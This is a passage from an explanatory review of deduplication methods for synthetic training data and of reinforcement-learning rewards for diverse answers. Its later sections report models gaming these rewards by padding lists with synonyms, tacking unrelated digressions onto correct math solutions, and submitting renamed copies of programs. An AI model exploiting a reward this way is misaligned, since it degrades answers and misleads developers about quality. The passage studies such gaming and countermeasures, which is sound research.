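1. Software splits each text into overlapping sequences of three characters, counting spaces: "wri", "rit", "ite" and so on. Ignoring capitals and the full stop, the first task has 48 different sequences and the second has 54.
2. The overlap is the number of sequences in both texts divided by the number in at least one. Here it is 43/59, or 0.73.
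3. Calculating this for every pair in a large collection would take too long. Instead, a hash function assigns each sequence an effectively random number, and the software stores only the smallest number for each text. Each of the 59 sequences is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. If it is one of the 43 shared sequences, both texts store the same number, and otherwise they store different ones. The chance of a match is therefore 43/59, exactly the overlap.
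4. The software repeats this with, say, 100 hash functions. The share of matches estimates the overlap, so this pair would have about 73 matches, give or take 4 or 5.

To avoid comparing every text with every other, the software can divide the 100 numbers into ten bands of ten and compare two texts only if they agree on a whole band. If *J* is the overlap, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − *J*¹⁰)¹⁰

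That is over 99.9% for an overlap of 0.95, 35% for our pair and less than 0.01% for an overlap of 0.3.

CuratorKIT's default threshold is 0.85, so both tasks stay in the collection. A threshold is meaningful only for a given sequence length. If the software compared pairs of neighbouring words instead of three-character sequences, the two tasks would share 5 of 13 sequences, an overlap of only 0.38.

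### Embedding distance

The third filter applies a similarity threshold to the task embeddings. It would probably catch our pair, because both tasks are requests for the same email.

Some developers set the threshold as a distance instead. *STELLAR-E* (Sordo, Du and colleagues, 2026) discards a question-answer pair if its distance from another pair is below a threshold. If the distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, a distance below 0.2 is the same as a similarity above 0.8. Taken literally, this rule would delete both copies, since each is close to the other. Comparing each pair only with those already kept saves one copy, but the number of pairs kept can then depend on the order in which they are compared, because similarity isn't transitive.

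Embeddings also take more computation than hashes. The 44.8 million image prompts form about 10¹⁵ pairs, so Ma and colleagues split the prompts into 128 groups, removed near-duplicates within each group, and then looked for remaining near-duplicates across groups.

### Shared wording and shared meaning

The table compares four new tasks with the original request to repair a heater. The overlaps are exact, but the last column gives only the values expected from a typical embedding model.

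| New task | Copy? | Same hash | Overlap | Embedding filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| write an email asking a landlord to repair a heater | yes | yes | 1.00 | catches it |
| Write an email asking your landlord to repair the heater. | yes | no | 0.73 | probably catches it |
| Send the owner of your flat a message about a cold radiator. | yes | no | 0.03 | may catch it |
| Write an email asking a landlord to remove a heater. | no | no | 0.79 | may delete it by mistake |

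The request to remove the heater overlaps more with the original than the reworded request to repair it does. Any overlap threshold that deletes the copy in the second row will therefore also delete the different task in the last row.

Long templates make this worse. Two image prompts might begin with the same 24 words about lighting and style, but one ends with "snow leopard" and the other with "wedding cake". They would share 23 of 27 pairs of neighbouring words, an overlap of 0.85, even though the pictures would look very different. Ma and colleagues chose embeddings over MinHash because their prompts often had similar phrasing but differed in critical details.

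Embeddings can also cause the opposite mistake by making different prompts look like copies. A request to repair something differs from a request to remove it, but if the rest of the sentence is the same, the two embeddings may be very close. The embeddings of "How many divisors does 196 have?" and "How many divisors does 169 have?" may also be close. If the critical difference between two image prompts is a number or a colour, a filter based on embeddings may delete one as a copy and reduce the variety it was meant to protect.

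### Where the thresholds come from

Ma and colleagues set their threshold at 0.8 and show it on a plot of similarity scores from a random subset of prompts. The plot shows how common each score was, but not whether the pairs above 0.8 were copies. Some of the 39 million deleted prompts may have differed in an important detail.

Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity Instruct*, report that they "manually confirmed" a threshold of 0.3 for a collection of instructions. They describe this number as the cosine similarity between their instructions and public benchmarks, the tests that developers use to compare models, so it does not seem to measure whether the instructions copy one another. There is still good reason to remove near-duplicates of test questions from training data, because they can inflate a model's score, as *SEDD* (2025) notes.

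A similarity threshold of 0.3 would also be surprisingly low, since an instruction might reach it just by sharing a topic with a test question. If 0.3 is a distance, it corresponds to a similarity of 0.7, which is much closer to the other published thresholds. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues call it a similarity.

The most careful of these methods comes from POLLUX, a benchmark for Russian-language models. In *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025), three models wrote 78,000 instructions for training an automatic judge. Removing duplicates and instructions with too much non-Russian text left 26,000. The duplicate filter compared only instructions for the same type of task, such as summarizing or giving advice, in two stages:

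1. It removed instructions with a score above 0.8 on either of two measures, the cosine similarity of embeddings and chrF, a measure of shared character sequences.
2. For the rest, it used separate thresholds for each type of task, based on instructions that human experts had written. Each threshold was the 95th percentile of the scores between pairs of expert instructions. If a synthetic instruction exceeded one of its thresholds, a language model judged whether it was a duplicate, and the software deleted it only if the answer was yes.

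Separate thresholds make sense because two summarizing tasks tend to share more wording than two riddles. The second stage also needs the judge because, by definition, about 5% of the expert pairs score above the 95th percentile. A type with 50 expert instructions has 1,225 pairs, so about 61 would exceed the threshold even if all 50 instructions were different. The first stage has no judge, so it could discard a task that differs from another in one decisive word.

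It is unclear how much the filter increased variety. Martynov and colleagues write that diversity rose significantly, but their table shows the average cosine distance falling from 0.380 to 0.349, which would mean diversity fell. If the column gives similarities instead, the filtered instructions were more varied than the expert ones (0.374), which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the synthetic instructions were less diverse overall. An average over all pairs is also a poor way to detect copies, as Zeng and colleagues' figure for image instructions showed.

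### Why 0.8 has no fixed meaning

A threshold chosen for one embedding model can be far too strict or too lenient for another. Suppose a model gives every text an embedding of length 1, and two texts have a similarity of *s*. A second model produces the same embeddings but adds one more number to each, always 1. The similarity is then

(*s* + 1) / (1 + 1) = (*s* + 1)/2

Suppose two models rank all pairs of texts by similarity in the same order, but the first scores unrelated texts 0 and the second scores them 0.5. A pair that scores 0.6 in the first model scores 0.8 in the second, so a threshold of 0.8 in the second model deletes everything that scored above 0.6 in the first. Real models can also disagree about the order.

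Ma and colleagues used a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, while Martynov and colleagues used the much larger gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct. Both set a threshold of 0.8, but the thresholds are not equivalent because the models differ, and neither can be compared directly with the 0.92 in one of CuratorKIT's examples. Lingo and Chhajer found far fewer near-duplicates after they switched to another embedding model.

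A threshold set as a percentile carries over better to a new embedding model. In the example with the extra number, the 95th percentile of the expert pairs would shift with all the other scores, so the same pairs would exceed it. Without a set of items known to be different, someone has to recheck pairs near the threshold whenever the embedding model changes.

### Which parts of an example to compare

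A training example usually contains more than an instruction, so a filter also has to define which parts must match. CuratorKIT chooses them according to the type of example, which amounts to a distinctness clause written in software. Its exact filter uses these rules:

| Type of example | Text that must match |
|---|---|
| an instruction with an answer | the instruction and the answer |
| a preference between two answers | the instruction, the preferred answer and the rejected answer |
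| several scored attempts at a task | the instruction and all the attempts |

Under the first rule, two examples with the same instruction and different answers count as different. That suits a developer who wants to teach a model several solutions to each problem. But a collection with one instruction and a million differently worded answers would also pass, so a developer who wants different tasks should compare only the instructions.

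The second rule can let contradictions through. If one example prefers answer A to answer B and another prefers B to A, their texts differ, so the filter presumably keeps both. Ignoring the order of the answers would reveal such pairs, but checking which preference is right would be better than deleting one example at random.

Comparing answers also helps catch an embedding filter's mistakes. If each question has only one correct answer, two questions with different answers must be different, even if their embeddings are almost identical. For example, the question about the divisors of 196 has the answer 9, and the one about 169 has the answer 3. Matching answers don't prove that two questions are the same, since 100 also has nine divisors.

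CuratorKIT can save its embeddings and compare later batches with them. This helps when a developer adds to a collection every month, because a filter that checks only the new batch would let in copies of last month's tasks.

### When a reworded copy helps

A paraphrase of an encyclopedia article contains no new facts, but it may still help a model learn the facts in the original. A model trained on ten copies of "The bridge opened in 1932" can learn to complete that exact sentence without being able to answer "When did the bridge open?" Across ten different wordings, the connection between the bridge and the date stays the same while the words around the date change.

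In *Kimi K2*, the Kimi Team (2025) tested this while developing a trillion-parameter model. They trained an early version on encyclopedia text in three ways and measured its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes through the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| original | 10 | 23.76% |
| one rewritten version | 10 | 27.39% |
| ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94% |

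The model read each passage ten times in some form under all three methods, so the gain of 5.2 points did not come from more exposure. However, 3.6 of those points came from replacing the original with a single rewrite, repeated word for word, perhaps because the rewrite stated the facts more clearly. Variety of wording can explain only the other 1.6 points. The report gives no margin of error, so these figures are only modest evidence for using many paraphrases.

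The Kimi Team produced the rewritten text by prompting a language model for different styles and perspectives. They split long documents into parts, had the model rewrite each part with the earlier parts as context, and joined the results. They then checked that each rewritten passage kept the meaning of its source. A filter that removes passages with similar meanings would tend to delete the ones that pass this check, so a developer who wants paraphrases has to add them after filtering or exempt them from it.

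Rewriting can also introduce errors, such as a changed date, that the trained model may then learn. The Kimi Team names factual accuracy as an unsolved problem for wider use of rewriting. For the final training data, they rewrote each collection of knowledge text at most twice.

The value of a paraphrase depends on what the model should learn. Different wordings of a request were useful to Greenstein and colleagues because the model had to recognise all of them. Ma and colleagues also added paraphrases after deleting seven-eighths of their prompts. They had a model write a longer version of each remaining prompt and kept both versions, so that the image generator would learn from short and detailed requests. Rewording the same task is much less useful when a developer wants a model to handle many kinds of task.

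### Does removing copies improve the trained model?

Most controlled experiments on removing duplicates use web text rather than synthetic data. One of the clearest is in *Primus* (2025), which describes cybersecurity training data. Removing duplicates reduced a collection from 1.21 billion tokens to 0.23 billion. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for two passes on this smaller set and, separately, on a random 0.23 billion tokens from the original collection. The version trained without duplicates did significantly better on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

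The two sets were the same size, so the benefit did not come from training on less text. In the random sample, copies took up space that other documents could have filled. If every document had about five copies, a random fifth of the full set would include about two-thirds of the different documents, and even fewer if some documents had many more copies than others.

Larger experiments had similar results. *GneissWeb* (2025) compared two models with 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens of web text, and found consistently higher scores after removing repeated passages. *FineWeb2* (2025) also used 350 billion tokens per model and found that removing near-duplicates generally helped, but how much it helped varied widely by language.

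Removing more copies is not always better, though. *FineWeb2* improved results further by repeating some documents according to how many copies they originally had, even in languages where removing duplicates had little or no effect. The number of copies of a web page may be a sign of its quality, since people tend to copy pages they find useful. This doesn't apply to synthetic tasks, where many copies mostly show that the task was easy for the model to produce. For an earlier English collection, FineWeb, *Primus* reports that removing duplicates within each snapshot of the web worked better than removing them across all snapshots.

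*ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a language model for manufacturing, used embeddings to remove copies and then tried a more aggressive method. The second method required more computation but did not further improve results on a test of recognising manufacturing terms.

The evidence is thinner for synthetic instructions. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling family of models, found many similar answers in synthetic data, especially for programming. Removing the most similar 10% to 20% of the data, as measured by embeddings of problems and answers, did not harm the model's core abilities. This suggests the model didn't need the copies, but it doesn't show that they were harmful or even less useful than other examples, since removing a random 10% to 20% might have made no difference either.

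The results for web text are compatible with the Kimi Team's, because a reworded copy can be better than an exact repeat and still be worse than a new text. Deleting copies helped in *Primus*, where each deletion made room for a different document. The Kimi Team kept the same documents throughout and gained by replacing identical repetitions with new wordings.

Synthetic instructions need the same kind of comparison. A developer could train one model on a full collection, a second on the collection without its near-duplicates, and a third on a random sample the size of the second. If the second model outperformed the third, the near-duplicates would be less useful than the average example. If it also outperformed the first, they would be making the model worse. None of these studies reports such a test for synthetic instructions.

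## What happens when a model is rewarded for different answers?

A filter deletes copies after a model has written them. Developers can also reward variety during training, so that the model writes fewer copies in the first place. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. GRPO, a common method, adjusts the model in proportion to

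(score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose three answers score 0.70 and a padded one scores 0.71. The padded answer gets the same boost as it would for scoring 0.80, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. A small but consistent advantage from padding can therefore change the model a great deal.

A loose definition of "different" is riskier in training than in a single request. An imperfect classifier, like the one in *NoveltyBench*, may be good enough for comparing models. But if a classifier supplies the reward, as in DARLING, training favours answers that the classifier wrongly labels as different, so its error rate may rise as the model learns.

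### Synonyms that cost nothing

The clearest case is the model that learned to pad its lists of emotions. Lian and colleagues scored each list in a way that was meant to treat synonyms fairly. Software changes every word to its base form ("happiness" to "happy") and replaces synonyms with a single word ("joyful" to "happy"). It then uses an emotion wheel, a chart that sorts specific emotions under a few basic ones, to put the words into groups. The score for a clip is the F1 measure described earlier, which here takes the form

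F1 = 2*h* / (*p* + *t*)

where *p* is the number of groups the model named, *t* is the number of correct groups, and *h* is the number that appear in both. The final score is the average over five different wheels.

Suppose three groups are correct and the model names three, two of them correctly. Its score is 4/6, or 0.67. If "happy" is already on the list, adding "joyful" leaves the score at 0.67. Adding a word from a new group raises the score to 0.86 if the word is right and lowers it to 0.57 if the word is wrong, so guessing raises the score on average if the word has more than a one in three chance of being right. A near-synonym is an especially low-risk guess because the score stays the same if the software merges it with an earlier word, and if not, it may match another label.

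The software correctly treated "happy" and "joyful" as the same emotion, but it should also have penalized the model for adding the second word. Merging duplicates stops them from earning points, but without a penalty the model has no reason to avoid them.

Lian and colleagues tried three penalties for lists with more words (*n*) than there are correct labels (*y*). Each penalty multiplies the score by a factor. For a list with all three correct labels and five synonyms, the strictest factor is 1/(8 − 3 + 1), or 1/6, so the list would score 0.17 instead of 1.

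| Factor | Value for eight words and three labels | Score on test clips | Overlong lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 68.39 | yes |
| log *y* / log *n* | 0.53 | 68.05 | no |
| *y* / *n* | 0.38 | 67.79 | no |
| 1 / (*n* − *y* + 1) | 0.17 | 67.44 | no |

All three penalties stopped the padding. The model without a penalty scored highest on the test, but this is weak evidence that its answers were better, because the test used the measure the model had learned to exploit.

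Lian and colleagues prefer the two milder penalties because the strictest one degraded the reward. A penalty can also be high enough to discourage correct answers. In the example with two correct groups out of three, adding a fourth word that is certain to be right raises the score from 0.67 to 0.86 before any penalty. After the penalty, the score is 0.43 with the strictest version, 0.64 with *y*/*n* and 0.68 with the logarithms. The first two penalties reward the model for leaving out a label it knows to be right. Since log 1 is 0, the logarithmic penalty gives a score of zero to any list of two or more words if the clip has only one correct label.

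These penalties also depend on the number of correct labels, which nobody knows for product ideas or stories. The fixed penalty per copy, described earlier for short lists, doesn't require that number.

### Irrelevant text that looks like variety

Padding can also occur inside each answer. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models with a bonus based on embeddings. They computed the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the answers in a group. For two answers with cosine similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*², which is 0 for copies and 1 for unrelated answers. For a larger group, it is the squared volume of the box that the embeddings span, which is 0 if any answer is an exact copy of another.

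The average distance between answers, an alternative to the determinant, can reward copies. Suppose two of four embeddings point in one direction and the other two point in the opposite direction. If distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, four of the six pairs are 2 apart and two are 0 apart, so the average is 1.33. Four embeddings at right angles to one another average 1. Two answers given twice each therefore get a higher average than four unrelated answers, while the determinant is 0 for the repeated answers and 1 for the unrelated ones.

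Chen and colleagues compared the two measures by training models to recommend a city to visit and then asking each model 100 times. The model trained on quality alone recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York three times. The model trained with average distance as a bonus named four cities, but 85 of its 100 answers were New Orleans or Asheville. The model trained with the determinant as a bonus named 11 cities, although 45 of its answers were Budapest. City names are easy to compare, so this is good evidence that the choice of measure affects what the model learns.

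The determinant worked less well on school mathematics when the quality reward checked only the final answer. The model learned to solve the problem correctly and then add irrelevant text. In one example, it worked out that Gretchen had 110 coins and then started on a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5.

Adding different digressions to the solutions increases the reward because the embedding represents the whole response. If two solutions have a similarity of 0.95, the determinant of their similarity matrix is about 0.10. If the digressions lower the similarity to 0.5, the determinant rises to 0.75, even though both responses solve the problem in the same way.

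Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by multiplying the diversity bonus by the similarity between the response and the prompt. The model then wrote digressions that resembled the prompt. For example, after solving a problem about how many hours Bobby spent on lunch and other breaks, it made up another about how long he walked his dog.

The digressions disappeared when a reward model, a model trained to rate answers, scored the entire response. Chen and colleagues give examples rather than rates, so it is unclear how common the digressions were before. This fix also gives up one advantage of mathematics problems, which is that software can check the final answer without a model's rating.

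### Limits on the bonus

A bonus for variety can also overwhelm the reward for quality. Chen and colleagues use the logarithm of the determinant, which is minus infinity if two answers are identical, so a single copy would outweigh any difference in quality. To avoid this, they add 1 to each number on the diagonal of the matrix. For two answers, the determinant then ranges from 3 for copies to 4 for unrelated answers, and the logarithm changes by only 0.29. If they added 0.1 instead, the determinant would range from 0.21 to 1.21 and the logarithm would change by 1.75, about six times as much.

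The table shows how the size of this addition affected a small model's answers to general instructions. Variety is the share of four-word sequences that are distinct across ten answers, and quality is a reward model's score.

| Number added | Variety | Average quality | Quality of the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 6.56 | 8.74 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 6.72 | 8.90 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 3.44 | 6.38 |

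The small difference in quality between the first two rows may mean nothing, since the paper elsewhere gives an average of 5.92 for the first setting. The drop in quality in the last row is much larger than that discrepancy. Nearly every phrase in that row was new, but even the best of ten answers was worse than a typical answer with the stronger limit.

Another defence is to reward variety only in answers that meet a quality standard. If the bonus is instead added to the quality reward for every answer, a wrong but unusual answer can outscore a correct one that repeats another. Chen and colleagues tested a method, developed by Jian Yao and colleagues, that rewards less predictable wording only in correct answers. On the mathematics problems, at least one of ten answers from Yao's method was correct 92.6% of the time, compared with 87.9% after ordinary training and 91.2% with the determinant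 bonus. On general instructions, answers from Yao's method averaged 4.71 for quality, below the 5.65 from ordinary training, perhaps because correctness is harder to define there.

Checking only the final answer would not have stopped the digressions about powers of 5 and dog walks, because those responses had already given the correct answer.

### Several answers in one response

These methods compare responses that the model writes separately. In multi-answer reinforcement learning, the model instead writes a fixed number of answers in a single response. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives one point for each correct answer. With that rule alone, a model could earn full marks by repeating one correct answer, so the paper also sets the whole reward to zero if any two answers are identical after normalisation.

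This rule catches only exact repeats. In a test on medical diagnosis, answers to one question included both "pleuritis" and "pleurisy", two names for the same condition. A model gains little reward from such pairs in this test, because a diagnosis scores only if it exactly matches an entry on the list of correct ones, and a second name for the same disease usually won't.

A list of programs is easier to pad because software accepts any program that passes the tests. Puri and colleagues show three programs that check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. The first converts both numbers to text and compares the lengths, while the second repeatedly divides by ten. The third uses the same method as the first but stores the text under new names before comparing the lengths. Puri and colleagues count programs as different if their syntax trees, which represent the structure of the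 code, differ. By that standard all three programs are different, although they use only two methods. The second program also gives the wrong answer for 0 and 5, because it counts no digits in 0.

When asked for three answers per problem, the trained model wrote an average of 2.98 different programs, compared with 2.09 when a model trained to give single answers was run three times. A figure near 3 is expected, because repeats earned nothing in training. The average number of correct programs rose from 0.98 to 1.35, but rewritten copies of a correct program may account for some of the increase. The accuracy of the first program is better evidence, because copies cannot raise it. It was 49%, compared with 29% for the single-answer model. On medical diagnosis, however, the accuracy of the first answer fell from 50% to 42%.

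The model must also give exactly three answers. If it has only two good ones, it has to invent a third, and a wrong answer doesn't reduce the reward. In another version, Puri and colleagues have the model give its confidence in each answer, from 0 to 1, and subtract the average squared error of these numbers from the reward. A wrong answer given with a confidence of 0.6 reduces the reward by 0.36/3, or 0.12, while one with a confidence of 0 doesn't reduce it. This rewards the model for giving low confidence to answers it added only to reach three.

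The model did not fully learn to match its confidence to its accuracy. On trivia questions with important information removed, its confidences in its three answers tended to add up to 1, which implies that one of the answers was certainly correct. But fewer than 30% of its lists contained the correct answer.

### Rewarding different strengths

In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) also have a model write several answers in one response, but they reward it for answers with different strengths. Their method requires several scores for each answer, such as one for each software test. They draw random weights for the scores, find the best answer under those weights, and repeat this with new weights. The reward for the list is the average weighted score of these best answers.

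Suppose a route through a maze gets one score for collecting gold and another for diamonds. Route A scores (1, 0) and route B scores (0, 1). If the weight on gold is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, with the rest on diamonds, two copies of A earn 0.5 on average, while A and B together earn 0.75. A copy adds nothing, so the method needs no separate uniqueness rule to withhold credit. Two answers count as the same if all their scores match. This is an equivalence relation, but it depends entirely on what the scores measure.

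The table compares this rule with the rule of Puri and colleagues.

| Two programs | Same by normalised text? | Same by test scores? | Same method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| one stores intermediate results under extra names | no | yes | yes |
| mergesort and insertion sort, both correct | no | yes | no |
| one program with two different bugs | no | no, if different tests fail | yes |
| one counts the letter "A", the other "a" | yes, if normalising ignores capitals | no, if a test separates them | yes |

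Test scores, like any comparison of outputs, count the two sorting algorithms in the second row as the same answer. A model could also pad its list, as the third row shows. If no program passes every test, two copies of one program with different bugs can both earn credit.

The reward can also give no credit for a useful compromise. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues give the example of an answer that scores (0.49, 0.49). It adds nothing to the reward for a list that contains A and B, because the better of those two always scores at least 0.5. But a person who wants some gold and some diamonds might prefer it to either.

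In tests of the method on several tasks, each response contained three answers. The table shows the best score among 3 or 30 answers on mazes and on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The final scoring used fixed weights.

| Training | Maze, best of 3 | Maze, best of 30 | MuSiQue, best of 3 | MuSiQue, best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, one answer per response | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
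| one answer, fixed weights | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| three answers, fixed weights | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| three answers, random weights | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

After ordinary training on mazes, the model did no better with 30 attempts than with three, which suggests that it kept giving much the same route. Random weights helped on both tasks, and the third row shows that asking for three answers was not enough by itself. However, the untrained model did best on mazes with 30 attempts, so the new reward reduced the narrowing caused by training but did not eliminate it.

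More variety did not always improve results. On MuSiQue, the model trained with three answers and fixed weights had more widely spread scores than the one trained with random weights, but its best answers were worse. On competitive programming problems, random weights did better than ordinary training when there were many attempts but worse when only one counted.

The method helps little if the scores mostly agree. In a test with five ratings of general answers, the ratings rose and fell together, and random weights did no better than the other methods. The method would also treat two very different product ideas as copies if they had the same ratings. Rewarding the difference between them would require another score that reflects it, such as whether each idea suits students or pensioners.
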